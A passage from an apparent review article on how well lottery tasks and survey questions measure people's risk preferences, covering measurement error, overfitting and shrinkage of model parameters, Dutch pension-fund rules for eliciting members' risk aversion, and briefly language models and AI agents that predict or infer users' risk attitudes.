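The students were aware that they took more risk in some tasks than in others. The estimated r was 0.39 on the menu, 0.60 on the Holt–Laury list, 0.63 in the bomb task and 0.84 on the list of sure amounts, and students on average rated their decisions as riskier in the tasks with lower r. When a student rated a decision one point riskier than their own average, the estimated r was about 0.13 lower. Students' numeracy scores had no significant link with how stable their answers were. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that people who knowingly take more risk in one task than in another are not making mistakes, so it is misleading to call them inconsistent.

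This evidence shows that students had some idea of what they were choosing, but it is weaker support for the claim that they wanted different amounts of risk. A student who has just picked a coin toss between €0 and €24 can see that the choice is risky, whatever led them to pick it. Holzmeister and Stefan also acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether preferences change from task to task or whether different tasks draw out different preferences. Both possibilities leave a fund with the same problem, because it still has to decide which task resembles a pension.

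### Correcting for measurement error

The main defence of lottery tasks is that researchers have been comparing noisy scores and mistaking the noise for disagreement. If they know how noisy each test is, they can run the ceiling calculation backwards:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(R₁ · R₂)

Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv developed a version of this correction that needs two copies of each task, such as two price lists with slightly different payoffs. It uses each copy to predict the other, so that it counts only the part of the score that appears in both. They applied it to four measures (three lottery tasks and a self-description) in a sample of 819 students. The raw correlations between the measures ranged from 0.13 to 0.47, and the corrected ones from 0.19 to 0.71.

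Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, repeated the exercise with 4,282 Dutch residents. Participants filled in three kinds of price list and did a time-budget task, in which they divided €75 between an earlier certain payment and a later one that might not arrive. They also rated their willingness to take risks in general and in their finances, career and health. One participant in five received up to €186, based on one of their decisions.

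| Pair of measures | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of price list | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.60 to 0.88 |
| Time-budget task and price list | 0.20 to 0.22 | 0.30 to 0.39 |
| Two self-descriptions | 0.35 to 0.62 | 0.53 to 0.94 |
| Lottery or time-budget task and self-description | 0.07 to 0.26 | 0.11 to 0.39 |

Different price lists seem to measure much the same thing, and most studies have underestimated how well they agree. The correlation rose from 0.29 to 0.60 when corrected for measurement error, which implies that the lists had a reliability of about 0.48. Perez and colleagues' estimate implies a similar reliability for the Holt–Laury list.

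Pedroni and the rest of the Basel–Berlin team, however, found that correcting for measurement error left their results largely unchanged. When Frey and colleagues corrected all 39 measures, the correlations rose substantially, but the gap between tasks and self-descriptions remained. These findings fit together if noise accounts for most of the disagreement between similar tasks and much less of it between different kinds of task. Bokern and colleagues show this within a single study, where the correlation between their time-budget task and the lists stayed below 0.4 after correction.

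When reliability is low, a small error in estimating it greatly changes the correlation corrected for unreliability. A raw correlation of 0.10 between two tasks becomes 0.40 if both have a reliability of 0.25. At the two ends of Bagaïni and colleagues' interval for reliability, 0.17 and 0.34, it becomes 0.59 and 0.29. Frey and colleagues cite advice to correct only measures with a reliability of at least 0.7, which few lottery tasks reach.

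The method also counts any repeated pattern in people's choices as preference, including a tendency to switch near the middle row of a price list. Some of the corrected agreement between price lists may therefore come from their shared layout.

A corrected correlation also describes a group. It estimates how similarly two price lists would rank people if each person could fill them in many times. It does not make a member's score from filling in one list once any more accurate, so a fund that has to place individual members must still use the noisy scores.

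### Behaviour outside the test

Two tests can agree with each other without predicting how people behave. In several studies, the measure that predicted behaviour best was a single survey question. Dohmen, Falk and colleagues studied this question in a representative survey of 22,019 German adults (*Individual Risk Attitudes*, 2009). Respondents choose a number from 0 to 10 to show whether they are generally "fully prepared to take risks" or try to avoid them.

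To test whether the answers predict choices when money is at stake, Dohmen and colleagues put the question to another 450 people, drawn in the same way, and then offered them paid lotteries in their own homes. People who described themselves as more willing to take risks took more risks in the lotteries, even after the researchers controlled for many other personal characteristics. In the large survey, the general question was related to all four behaviours they examined: holding shares, being self-employed, playing sports and smoking. Questions about a specific area were better predictors within that area; the question about health risks, for example, was the best predictor of smoking. In an earlier version of the paper, Dohmen, Falk and colleagues (2005) reported that the general question predicted every behaviour they looked at and that a standard lottery measure did not.

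Respondents in that survey reported their own behaviour, so both measures in each comparison came from the same person. Bokern and colleagues partly avoided this problem by taking savings, investments, debts and self-employment from Dutch government registers. They studied seven outcomes, including two self-reported ones about following COVID-19 advice. After they corrected for measurement error, each self-description was significantly related to at least six of the seven outcomes, while each lottery or time-budget task was significantly related to at most three.

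The differences in size matter more to a pension fund. About 30% of the participants' households held investments. People who scored one standard deviation higher on willingness to take financial risks were 11 percentage points more likely to hold some. For the price lists and the time-budget task, the difference was one or two points and not statistically significant. Noise alone can't explain why these differences are so small. Perez and colleagues estimate that error in the Holt–Laury list roughly halves the effects researchers find when they use it to explain behaviour. Doubling one or two points gives only two to four, and Bokern and colleagues had already corrected for measurement error.

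The tasks were better at predicting who held investments among people who clearly understood them. Bokern and colleagues repeated the analysis with the 1,114 participants who made no mistakes and rated the instructions as completely clear. In that group, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-point higher chance of holding investments for one kind of price list, 7 points for another and 5 points for the time-budget task, compared with 13 points for the question about financial risks. The margins of error are wide in this smaller group, and the tasks did not improve much for the other outcomes. Still, misunderstanding may explain part of the lottery tasks' weakness in predicting investment holding, the outcome closest to a pension decision.

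Both approaches predicted behaviour less well in other studies. Bokern and colleagues summarise one with 661 people in Britain, in which no measure was significantly related to more than two of eight behaviours, and one with 760 people in rural Thailand, in which none was related to more than three of eleven. In *Do Measures of Risk Attitude in the Laboratory Predict Behavior Under Risk*, Gary Charness and others tested 1,122 Dutch people. Their measures were related to other financial decisions in the laboratory, and the simpler ones did best. But none of the measures, including the general question and the question about financial risks, was related to risk-taking outside the laboratory.

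Hypothetical lotteries have some support too. Jonathan Beauchamp and others measured the risk preferences of 11,418 Swedish twins using only self-descriptions and hypothetical lottery questions. They found that these preferences were strongly related to most of the behaviours they examined, and that the relationships were considerably larger after they corrected for measurement error.

### What a self-description measures

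Frey and colleagues used their 39 measures to look for a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor found in intelligence tests. They found one that was very stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between scores six months apart. But it came from the self-descriptions and the reports of risky habits, and it explained little or none of the variation in the behavioural tasks. When they kept only the 13 measures that fitted the model best, none of them was a behavioural task.

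The factor might reflect only how bold or careful people think they are, which would influence all their answers, but Frey and colleagues think it reflects more than that. They cite research on impulsivity, a related trait, in which people's descriptions of themselves correlated at about 0.5 with descriptions by people who knew them, while laboratory tasks correlated with those descriptions at about 0.1.

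Arslan, Brümmer and colleagues (2020), in *How People Know Their Risk Preference*, asked 3,493 people in Germany the general question and then what they had been thinking of when they answered. Most people remembered things they had done. Among those who named an identifiable risk, 53% clearly described one they had taken and only 2% one they had avoided. Other people guessed each person's score from these short explanations alone, and their guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.27. The answers therefore rest partly on experiences that others interpret in a similar way.

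People were thinking of different risks, though. Investments came up most often, closely followed by relationships, traffic and careers. Older people rarely mentioned careers and more often mentioned traffic, health and safety. If a 30-year-old chooses 7 while thinking of a job change and a 70-year-old chooses 7 while thinking of cycling in the city, their equal scores are poor evidence that both would accept the same chance of a loss in their pension. A question about financial risks narrows the range, and in Bokern and colleagues' data the answers to it were also the most closely related to investing.

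Dohmen and colleagues point out that two people with the same attitude to risk will give different answers if one believes the world is more dangerous than the other does. An answer of 7 also has no unit, so it can't go into a utility function or give the certainty equivalent of a 50% chance of $100. A fund that wants to use it to choose a portfolio must first decide which answers belong in which risk class.

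People judge their willingness to take risks by looking back at what they have done, so a link between their answers and their behaviour may exist because the behaviour shaped the answers. Someone who owns shares can reasonably conclude that they are willing to take financial risks, and say so in a survey. Bokern and colleagues' register data on investments are from 1 January 2020, but their participants answered the questions in May and June. The 11-point difference shows that the question identifies people who already invest, but not how well it would forecast later choices. Bagaïni and colleagues note that studies of prediction are scarce in this field. A pension fund could run one by giving new members the question and a short price list before they choose a portfolio, then comparing their answers to both with the portfolios they hold a few years later.

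## Keeping the model from overfitting

A fund that wants to forecast its members' choices also has to decide how many parameters to fit to each person's answers. Apart from a term for errors, expected utility needs one, r. Tversky and Kahneman's version of prospect theory needs five: two exponents for the value function, the coefficient of loss aversion and two weighting parameters. The extra parameters let prospect theory match patterns that expected utility can't, but they also let it overfit, which means that it matches chance features of the data collected and predicts new cases less well as a result.

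### Twelve answers from one person

Suppose a person with an r of 0.3 states certainty equivalents for twelve lotteries, including a 5% chance of $100. Their true value for that lottery is $1.38, but they misread the question and say $10. Expected utility can't match this answer without fitting the other eleven worse, so the estimate of r stays near 0.3 and the $10 shows up as an error. Prospect theory can match the $10 by giving the 5% chance a larger weight. This improves its fit to the twelve answers, but if it matches the $10 exactly, it will predict that the person values a 5% chance of $1,000 at $100, when their true value is about $14.

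Regression theory gives a rule for the average size of this effect. If a model has k parameters, a person gives n answers and the errors in those answers have a variance of σ², the average squared miss is

σ² · (1 − k/n) on the answers used for fitting

σ² · (1 + k/n) on new answers to the same questions.

The rule is exact only for correctly specified models that are linear in their parameters. Prospect theory is not linear in its parameters, so the figures below are a rough guide. They assume that a person's certainty equivalents typically vary by $10.

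| Answers | Parameters | Typical miss on the fitted answers | Typical miss on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | $9.60 | $10.40 |
| 12 | 5 | $7.60 | $11.90 |
| 138 | 1 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| 138 | 5 | $9.80 | $10.20 |

With twelve answers, the five-parameter model looks $2 better and is really $1.50 worse. With 138 answers, the difference almost disappears.

The disadvantage of the simple model is that it may be wrong. If expected utility can't describe a person's choices, even the best r will leave some error, however many answers the person gives. With twelve answers, the one-parameter model predicts better as long as this built-in error is below about $5.80. With 138 answers, the limit falls to $1.70. Statisticians call this the bias–variance trade-off. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) uses it to explain why psychological theories have predicted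 choices well when data were scarce: a theory excludes most patterns in advance, so a few answers are enough to fit it.

### Prospect theory on new choices

Glöckner and Pachur (2012), in *Cognitive models of risky choice*, tested whether prospect theory's extra parameters improve its predictions. Their 64 participants each chose between 138 pairs of lotteries, with payoffs between −€1,000 and €1,200, and came back a week later for another 138. They fitted prospect theory to each person's choices in one session and checked how well it predicted that person's choices in the other. It predicted better than expected utility, prospect theory with the same parameters for everyone, picking the higher average payoff, and several rules of thumb. All the parameters correlated across the two sessions, most strongly in a simple version of the theory.

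Data on 138 choices are enough for prospect theory to predict one person's choices better than simpler models do, but not enough to determine its parameters well. *Toward Generalizable Estimation of Behavioral Models with Parameter Dependencies* (Broomell, Sloman and He, 2026) reanalysed the same data and found that every parameter estimate depended on the others. The typical participant had a loss aversion of 1.35 and clear probability weighting. For one person with those parameters, answers to the 138 questions would rule out expected utility only 46% of the time. Across new sets of 138 questions drawn at random from the original ones, that figure ranged from 29% to 61%. Two combinations of parameters can predict nearly the same choices, so a model that predicts well can still give an unreliable estimate of loss aversion.

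Which parameters a model has can matter as much as how many it has. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) uses certainty equivalents from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers. Within each group, the paper fits several models to nine tenths of the data and uses them to predict the remaining tenth. The table gives each model's average error relative to that of a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees.

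| Model | Free parameters | Error relative to random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 1 (curvature of utility) | 1.21 |
| Probability weighting only | 1 (slope of the weights) | 1.12 |
| Probability weighting only | 2 (slope and height) | 1.08 |
| Prospect theory | 4 | 1.06 |

Replacing curvature with the slope of the weighting function improves predictions more than adding three parameters to that slope. These models use one set of parameters to predict a whole group, so they have about 2,750 observations per parameter on average and little risk of overfitting. A fund with twelve answers per member lacks this protection, but it can reduce the risk by also using other members' answers to estimate each member's parameters.

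### Shrinkage, step by step

Suppose that a fund knows that r averages 0.4 among its members and has a standard deviation of 0.3. One member's answers give an r of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.6. An r of 1.0 is possible, but an error of that size could easily have turned a 0.5 into a 1.0. Shrinkage pulls the member's estimate towards the average according to how noisy it is:

1. Square the spread between members: 0.3² = 0.09.
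2. Square the standard error: 0.6² = 0.36.
3. Divide the first by the sum of both to get the weight on the member's own answers: 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2.
4. Move that fraction of the way from the average to the member's score: 0.4 + 0.2 × (1.0 − 0.4) = 0.52.

A 50% chance of $100 is worth nothing to someone with an r of 1.0 and about $24 to someone with an r of 0.52. If r and the errors follow bell curves, only about 4% of the members who score 1.0 have a true r that high.

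The weight is the test's reliability, which increases with more questions. With four times as many independent answers, the standard error falls to 0.3, the weight rises to 0.5 and the estimate becomes 0.70. With sixteen times as many, the weight is 0.8 and the estimate is 0.88.

For a randomly chosen member, the raw score typically misses the true r by 0.6, and the shrunken estimate by 0.27. A fund that ignored the answers and gave everyone the average r of 0.4 would typically miss by 0.30. A test this noisy therefore adds little to the average even after shrinkage, and using the raw scores doubles the error.

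In practice the fund has to estimate the average and spread from the raw scores. In this example the scores would have a variance of 0.45, because they contain both real differences and errors. Subtracting the error variance of 0.36 leaves 0.09 for the real differences. A hierarchical model estimates the population distribution of the parameters and each person's parameters together. It shrinks a person's estimates further toward the population average when their answers are less informative.

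### What hierarchical fitting gains, and what it erases

Hierarchical fitting works best when people are alike. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Wagenmakers (2011), in *Hierarchical Bayesian parameter estimation for cumulative prospect theory*, simulated choices from known parameters and tried to recover them. The hierarchical estimates were somewhat closer to the true values, and varied less, than those from fitting each person alone. But the simulated people all had the same parameters, so pulling their estimates together could only help. Murphy and ten Brincke (2018), in *Hierarchical Maximum Likelihood Parameter Estimation for Cumulative Prospect Theory*, used maximum likelihood instead of Bayesian estimation. In the working-paper version, they report that their hierarchical method significantly improved on fitting people separately.

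Scheibehenne and Pachur (2014), in *Using Bayesian hierarchical parameter estimation to assess the generalizability of cognitive models*, fitted prospect theory and a rival theory to the data from Glöckner and Pachur's two sessions, both hierarchically and person by person. For both theories, the hierarchical estimates from the two sessions were closer together in absolute terms than the person-by-person estimates, but they predicted second-session choices no better. The average probability that prospect theory gave to the option a person chose differed by about 0.3 percentage points between the methods.

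The hierarchical method did score better on deviance, a measure that penalizes confident mistakes. Giving a 1% probability to a choice that the person then makes adds about three times as much to the deviance as giving it 20%. The hierarchical fits assumed noisier choices, so their predictions were less extreme. This helps a fund that needs to know how confident it can be in a prediction, though the method won't predict more choices correctly.

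Shrinkage also erased real differences between people. In the rival theory, the parameter for how precisely a person chooses correlated at 0.74 between sessions when the researchers fitted each person alone, but at 0.29 when they fitted everyone together in a hierarchical model. Individual fitting gave values from near 0 to about 4, and a few people had high values both times. Hierarchical fitting gave everyone a value between about 0.1 and 0.3. Scheibehenne and Pachur attribute the loss to the fact that different combinations of curvature and choice error can explain the same choices. When the data can't separate two parameters, the estimate of each is uncertain, and the model pulls both strongly towards the average. When they held the precision parameter fixed, the curvature parameter shrank much less.

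In the fund's example, a member whose true r is 1.0 will get an average estimate of 0.52, even if the questions are fair. About 2% of members have an r at least that high, and for them the average error is always towards more risk than they want. The fund can reduce this error by asking people with extreme scores more questions, which gives their answers more weight in the estimate. If retired members are more cautious as a group, the fund can also shrink their estimates towards the average for retired members instead of the average for all members.

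Shrinkage can't correct a change that affects everybody. *Reliability of Decision-Making and Reinforcement Learning Computational Parameters* reports that 49 people who did a gambling task twice were less risk averse, less loss averse and more consistent the second time. Fitting both sessions under one shared population distribution hardly changed this. A fund that surveys its members every year should therefore expect their answers to drift somewhat towards risk because they become familiar with the questions.

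### Why random held-out questions are too easy

The usual protection against overfitting is to set some answers aside at random, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts the ones set aside. This can reveal that a model has fitted people's mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the model works on a different kind of question.

The Holt–Laury list is a clear example. Suppose someone switches once, from A to B, and each of their ten answers is hidden in turn. A rule that copies the answer from the row above, or from the row below when the first row is hidden, gets nine of the ten right. The rule contains no theory of risk and can't predict choices outside the list. Any set of similar questions has this weakness to some degree, because each hidden question closely resembles some of the visible ones. Glöckner and Pachur's second session is a harder test because it took place a week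 later, but 38 of its 138 problems were the same as in the first session and the rest came from the same three sets.

A harder test hides a whole type of question. Suppose that a fund runs a pilot with 48 questions, which combine four stake sizes ($100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000), three probabilities (5%, 50% and 90%) and two wordings (gains and losses), with two questions for each combination. It can then run three tests:

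- Fit the model to three stake sizes (36 questions), predict the 12 questions at the fourth, and repeat for each size.
- Fit it to two probabilities (32 questions), predict the 16 questions at the third, and repeat.
- Fit it to one wording (24 questions), predict the other 24, and swap.

The most informative test hides the $100,000 questions, because the fund will also apply the model to sums larger than those in most of its questions. A constant r of 0.3 would probably pass a random test on Holt and Laury's small lotteries, but it fails on their large ones. In each test, the fund should compare the model's predictions with simpler ones, such as that the member picks the option with the higher average payoff, or picks what most other members chose. If the model doesn't predict answers to the hidden type of question better than these do, its parameters reflect the questionnaire more than the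 person.

Random hold-outs remain useful for choosing between error models or checking for mistakes. A model that predicts poorly on a type of question held out of the fitting may still be the best one available. If so, the fund should use it only for sums and probabilities similar to those in the questions the fund has asked.

### Moving a model to a new group

Andrews and colleagues ran a test of this kind across groups of people. They fitted each model to one of their 44 samples and predicted the certainty equivalents in another, for every pair of samples. They divided the prediction error by the smallest error any of their methods could reach when fitted directly to the second sample. A score of 1 means the model predicted the second sample as well as the best method fitted to it.

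Within a single group, the random forest and another machine-learning method had each beaten both expected utility and prospect theory in 38 of the 44 samples. The ranking reversed when the models were applied to a different group. The middle 90% of scores, where higher is worse, ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both transferred almost perfectly in good cases, but the random forest did much worse in bad ones.

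Andrews and colleagues found that the random forest had trouble when the lotteries changed, but much less when only the people did. Thirty of their samples came from one study in 30 countries, where nearly everybody saw the same 27 lotteries. Among those samples, the errors of the economic models and the machine-learning methods were indistinguishable. The random forest's flexibility, which could let it fit the quirks of one group, therefore doesn't fully explain its trouble.

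Their simplified example shows why. Suppose a group values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. Expected utility fits this with an r of about 0.42, and a decision tree fits it by predicting $3 for every lottery. If a second group values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose a third group sees a lottery that pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and values it at $11. Expected utility predicts about $10.90, while the tree still predicts $3.

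The real data show the same pattern. In three samples, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the random forest was fitted to one of these and used to predict other samples, its error averaged about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when it was fitted to one of the remaining samples. The Holt–Laury list also keeps its prizes fixed, so a flexible model fitted to it alone would predict other choices poorly. Fitting the models to three samples instead of one narrowed the gap.

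Kobayashi and Lucia (2023), in *Robust Estimation of Risk Preferences*, propose a more cautious way to extrapolate. They estimate a set of utility functions compatible with a person's choices, rather than a single model, and predict a choice only when every function in the set ranks the same lottery higher. They registered an experiment with 500 people and 135 choices each to test whether these coarser predictions are more accurate than those of specific theories or machine learning. The registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results.

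### Thirteen thousand problems

With enough data, flexible models should predict best, at least on questions like the ones they were fitted to. For *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) collected more than 240,000 judgments on over 13,000 lottery problems. By the rule for twelve answers, fitting a thousand extra parameters to that many judgments raises the squared error on new answers by less than half a percent. They argue that standard machine learning had predicted human choices poorly mainly because the data were scarce and the choices noisy. For smaller data sets, they trained a neural network first on artificial choices generated by an existing theory and then on real ones. This is shrinkage applied to a whole model, because the network starts at the theory and moves away from it only as far as the real choices require.

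With only a few hundred problems to learn from, it was still hard to predict choices without behavioural theory. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (2019) describes a competition to predict choices on new problems. All but one of the submitted models drew on behavioural theory, and seven combined it with machine learning.

Peterson and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, used the large data set choices13k to search for better theories. They restricted their neural networks to interpretable forms, such as a utility function or a weighting function, and let the data determine the shapes of those functions. The resulting model predicted the choices more accurately than earlier theories.

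Some of that accuracy came from patterns specific to one data set. Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, compared models across several data sets. They found that when one lottery was plainly better than the other, the shares choosing each option in choices13k were consistently closer to 50–50 than they should have been. They suspected that the online participants chose more randomly. To test this, they added structured noise to a network trained on a laboratory study, and the combination predicted choices13k better than any other model that had not been trained on that data set.

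If online participants answer at random a fifth of the time, one in ten will take $2.00 over $3.85, and a network trained on their choices will predict that one in ten of any group will do so. Its predictions will look accurate on a random tenth of the data held out from training, because those participants are just as careless. If a fund applied the network to members who read the questions carefully, it would underestimate how often they pick the better option, and its other predictions would probably be too close to 50–50 as well. A model with an explicit error term is easier to correct, because the fund can re-estimate that term for its own members.

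### Language models trained on people's choices

Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) have since applied the same approach to two-player games in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*. They trained a neural network on 90,000 decisions in more than 2,400 games, and it predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour.

Also in 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a language model further trained on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It predicted the behaviour of people left out of the training better than existing cognitive models in almost every experiment. Those people had done the same experiments as the people in the training data, so this test resembles a random hold-out. The team also reported good predictions for new tasks, which is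 stronger evidence that the model generalises. It is still unclear whether such a model would predict well at the stakes a fund faces, which no experiment has paid out.

Language models without this training match people's choices poorly. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 Americans many versions of three pairs of lotteries. Among the leading models they tested, all since superseded, the highest correlation with the human choices was 0.42. Models trained for mathematical reasoning almost always picked the lottery with the higher average payoff, but the human participants did not. A general model can still do better when it sees a person's own answers, as one did in Ellis and Huang's experiment.

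### Could the model have fitted anything?

A model may predict well because it has captured something about people, or because it is flexible enough to match almost any answers. Held-out data can't fully separate these explanations, because a very flexible model also predicts well when it has enough data. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) measures flexibility directly by fitting the model to answers from invented people.

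*Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019) applies a measure called completeness to predictions of certainty equivalents. Completeness compares a model's error with the error of a naive rule and with the smallest error any rule could reach. The naive rule here is that everyone values a lottery at its average payoff. In data on 25 lotteries over gains, the naive rule had a squared error of 98.32, prospect theory 63.75 and the best possible rule 61.87. Prospect theory therefore delivers (98.32 − 63.75) / (98.32 − 61.87), or 95%, of the possible improvement. Even the best rule has a large error because one rule for everybody can't predict how people differ.

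Restrictiveness applies the same comparison to made-up data:

1. Invent certainty equivalents for all the lotteries at random, keeping only sets in which each value lies between the two payoffs and a better lottery never has a lower value.
2. Fit the model to the invented values and divide its squared error by that of the naive rule.
3. Repeat many times and average. A result near 0 means that the model can fit nearly anything, and a result near 1 means that it rules out most of what people might conceivably do.

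Suppose someone values a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of $100 at $45, $48 and $52. Expected utility with its best-fitting r, about −0.6, removes only 8% of the naive rule's error, for a score of 0.92. A two-parameter weighting function with an almost flat slope matches all three values to within a dollar, for a score of nearly 0. No ordinary person answers like this, so the weighting function's ability to fit these answers is not evidence in its favor.

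Fudenberg and colleagues did this with 100 invented data sets for each of four models.

| Free parameters | Completeness on real data | Restrictiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature (expected utility) | 18% | 0.81 |
| Curvature and slope of the weights | 84% | 0.43 |
| Slope and height of the weights | 91% | 0.49 |
| All three | 95% | 0.29 |

The full model removes 95% of the avoidable error in real people's choices (its completeness), but it also removes 71% on average in invented data, so its success with real data is less impressive than it looks. Dropping the curvature lowers completeness by only four points and makes the model much more restrictive, meaning that it fits invented data less well. Dropping the height of the weights instead is worse on both measures. Restrictiveness also depends on how the researchers invent the data. When they varied the random process slightly, the full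 model's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41, and on lotteries with three payoffs it rose to 0.50.

These scores treat every parameter value as equally acceptable, but nobody who knows the literature would expect a nearly flat weighting function. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, counts the published values as part of the theory. She draws parameters at random from the range that earlier studies found, rather than fitting them to the data, and scores the predictions. Prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, and expected utility keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion, a theory in which people give extra weight to outcomes that disappoint them, keeps 3%. The published values also exclude most of the behaviour that the formulas allow, so prospect theory with those values is about as restrictive as disappointment aversion and predicts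 far better.

A fund with few answers per member can use this result by starting from published prospect-theory parameters and adjusting them to its members' answers only as far as the reliability of those answers justifies. It should be more careful with losses, where Einsiedler found the published values fit less well than for gains.

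## Using the estimate to decide for someone

An estimate of r affects people only when someone uses it to choose a portfolio, book a flight or buy something for them. Dutch pension funds have to use such estimates to invest for their members, and the rules encourage them to ask lottery questions. Clatterbuck and colleagues advise developers of AI agents against lottery questions and propose five broad risk classes instead.

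### The Dutch rule

The Netherlands reformed its pension law in July 2023. Under Article 52b of the Pensions Act, a provider whose pensions depend on investment returns must establish its members' attitude to risk and check it at least once every five years and after any major change. The provider must use a survey of members, scientific findings and data about the members. Article 14v of the implementing decree requires the survey to yield at least the group's relative risk aversion, r. *Leidraad risicopreferentieonderzoeken* (2023), a guideline from the Dutch financial markets authority (AFM), sets out these rules and the regulator's interpretation of them.

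The AFM distinguishes risk tolerance from risk capacity. Risk tolerance is how much investment risk a member wants in their total retirement income, and the fund has to ask members about it. Risk capacity is how much risk a member can bear. It depends on their age, savings, future earnings and state pension, which the fund can often find in its own records.

The law prescribes no single method. AFM accepts price lists, investment tasks, time budgets and choice sequences, in which each choice between two pensions determines the next pair. It does not accept the 0–10 question about general willingness to take risks on its own, because the answer doesn't give an r, so it can't determine an investment policy. AFM also wants funds to show amounts as net monthly income, including the state pension and corrected for inflation, and to use moderate odds such as 50–50. This is meant to keep loss aversion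 and probability weighting out of the answers. As a result, the survey collects nothing about rare, severe losses, although AFM allows funds to study loss aversion separately.

*Haal waardevolle inzichten uit het RPO* (2024), by the regulator AFM, reviews the surveys of ten funds. Some questions offered a higher expected pension with hardly any extra risk, so the answers did not measure risk tolerance. In a few surveys, one option was worse in every scenario shown, and AFM notes that members sometimes consistently choose such an option. Four of the ten surveys did not make clear whether the amounts allowed for inflation. One fund repeated its first question at the end and excluded members who contradicted themselves from the estimate of r. This detects confusion with only one extra question, but excluding people can bias the sample, as it does with the Holt–Laury list.

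### From r to a portfolio

Economists often convert r into a portfolio with a formula by Robert Merton:

proportion in shares = extra return expected from shares / (r × variance of that return)

If shares return 4 percentage points a year more than safe assets, with a standard deviation of 20%, the variance is 0.04 and the formula reduces to 1/r. Someone with an r of 2 should hold 50% in shares, and someone with an r of 5 should hold 20%.

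The percentage applies to everything the member will live on, including the state pension and future earnings. Two members with an r of 5 and total resources of €500,000 should each have €100,000 in shares. The 30-year-old has saved only €50,000 so far, and the rest is future contributions and state pension, so all of the savings should go into shares. The 65-year-old has saved €250,000 and should have 40% of it in shares. The same tolerance for risk can lead to very different portfolios, which is why AFM expects funds to count at least the state pension and future earnings.

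### Three methods in one pension fund

In *The risk elicitation puzzle in a representative sample*, Goossens, Knoef and colleagues (2022) used three methods to measure the risk attitudes of 1,601 members of the Dutch construction industry's pension fund. The members' average age was 59, and 95% were men. They received no money based on their answers, but they read in the survey that their choices would help make their pension better and more personal.

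The choice sequence had five questions. In the first, pension A paid €2,380 a month if things went better than expected and €2,080 if they went worse, while pension B paid €3,270 or €2,050. Each outcome had a 50% chance. B paid €890 more in the good case and €30 less in the bad one, so only someone with an r above about 13 should prefer A.

The second method was a menu in the style of Eckel and Grossman, again with 50–50 chances:

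| Pension | If better than expected | If worse than expected | r of a person who picks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | €2,050 | €1,970 | above 4.37 |
| B | €2,150 | €1,900 | 1.84 to 4.37 |
| C | €3,000 | €1,500 | −0.80 to 1.84 |
| D | €3,200 | €1,100 | below −0.80 |

In the time-budget task, members divided €10,000 between two guaranteed payments, one in a year and another five or ten years after that, at several interest rates. The estimate of r comes from how strongly a member shifts money towards the later date when the interest rate rises.

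The last column of the next table applies Merton's formula, with the same assumptions as before, to the median r from each method.

| Method | Median r | Share of members who look risk seeking | Proportion in shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | 3.11 | 3% | 32% |
| Choice sequence | 5.55 | 7% | 18% |
| Time budget | 0.23 | 21% | over 100% |

The methods also ranked members differently. The rank correlation was 0.46 between the menu and the choice sequence, and 0.01 between the time budget and each of the other two. For 728 members (45%), neither the choice-sequence estimate nor the time-budget estimate fell inside the interval that the member's menu choice implied. Both estimates fell inside it for only 133 members (8%).

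Goossens and colleagues then simulated 10,000 members who each had a true r, and varied how many of them answered at random. For each member, they counted how many of the two estimates fell inside the menu interval. The real members averaged 0.63, compared with 1.97 for simulated members who never erred, 0.90 when half of them answered at random and 0.49 when all of them did. On a measure based on rankings, the real members almost exactly matched the simulation with half answering at random. The researchers conclude that at least half the members may in effect have chosen at random, because they were confused or did not know their own preferences. Removing people who rushed through the questionnaire hardly changed the results.

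That conclusion assumes that all three methods measure the same r. The time budget contains no risk, so a member could answer both it and the coin tosses carefully and still get two unrelated numbers. The correlation of 0.46 between the two coin-toss methods suggests that members were less confused than the simulation implies. But even those two methods give levels of r that differ by enough to nearly halve the holding in shares.

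Averaging over a cohort doesn't solve this. With 200 members, random variation gives the average r from the choice sequence a standard error of about 0.6. The averages from the choice sequence and the menu were 8.91 and 3.26, a gap about nine times larger. A fund's choice of method can therefore affect the average more than its members' answers do. In *A comparison of risk preference elicitation methods and presentation formats*, Goossens and colleagues compared a "serious game" with an ordinary questionnaire and found that the method and the members' characteristics had more influence than the format.

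One response is to combine methods. Alserda (2017), in *Measuring Normative Risk Preferences*, combined a lottery method and two qualitative ones into a single score for each of 9,235 pension fund members. A combined score depends less on the quirks of any one method, but the fund still has to decide which r to assign to each score.

### Three kinds of data for an AI agent

An AI agent faces a similar problem, but no regulator chooses the method for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues divide the task into three steps: collect information about the user's behaviour or judgments, build a model of the risk attitude behind it, and use the model to choose actions the user will approve of. They match each kind of information to a way of training or instructing the agent.

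| Information about the user | How the agent learns from it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Past behaviour | It imitates the choices, or infers what the user was trying to achieve | Records seldom show the options that the user turned down |
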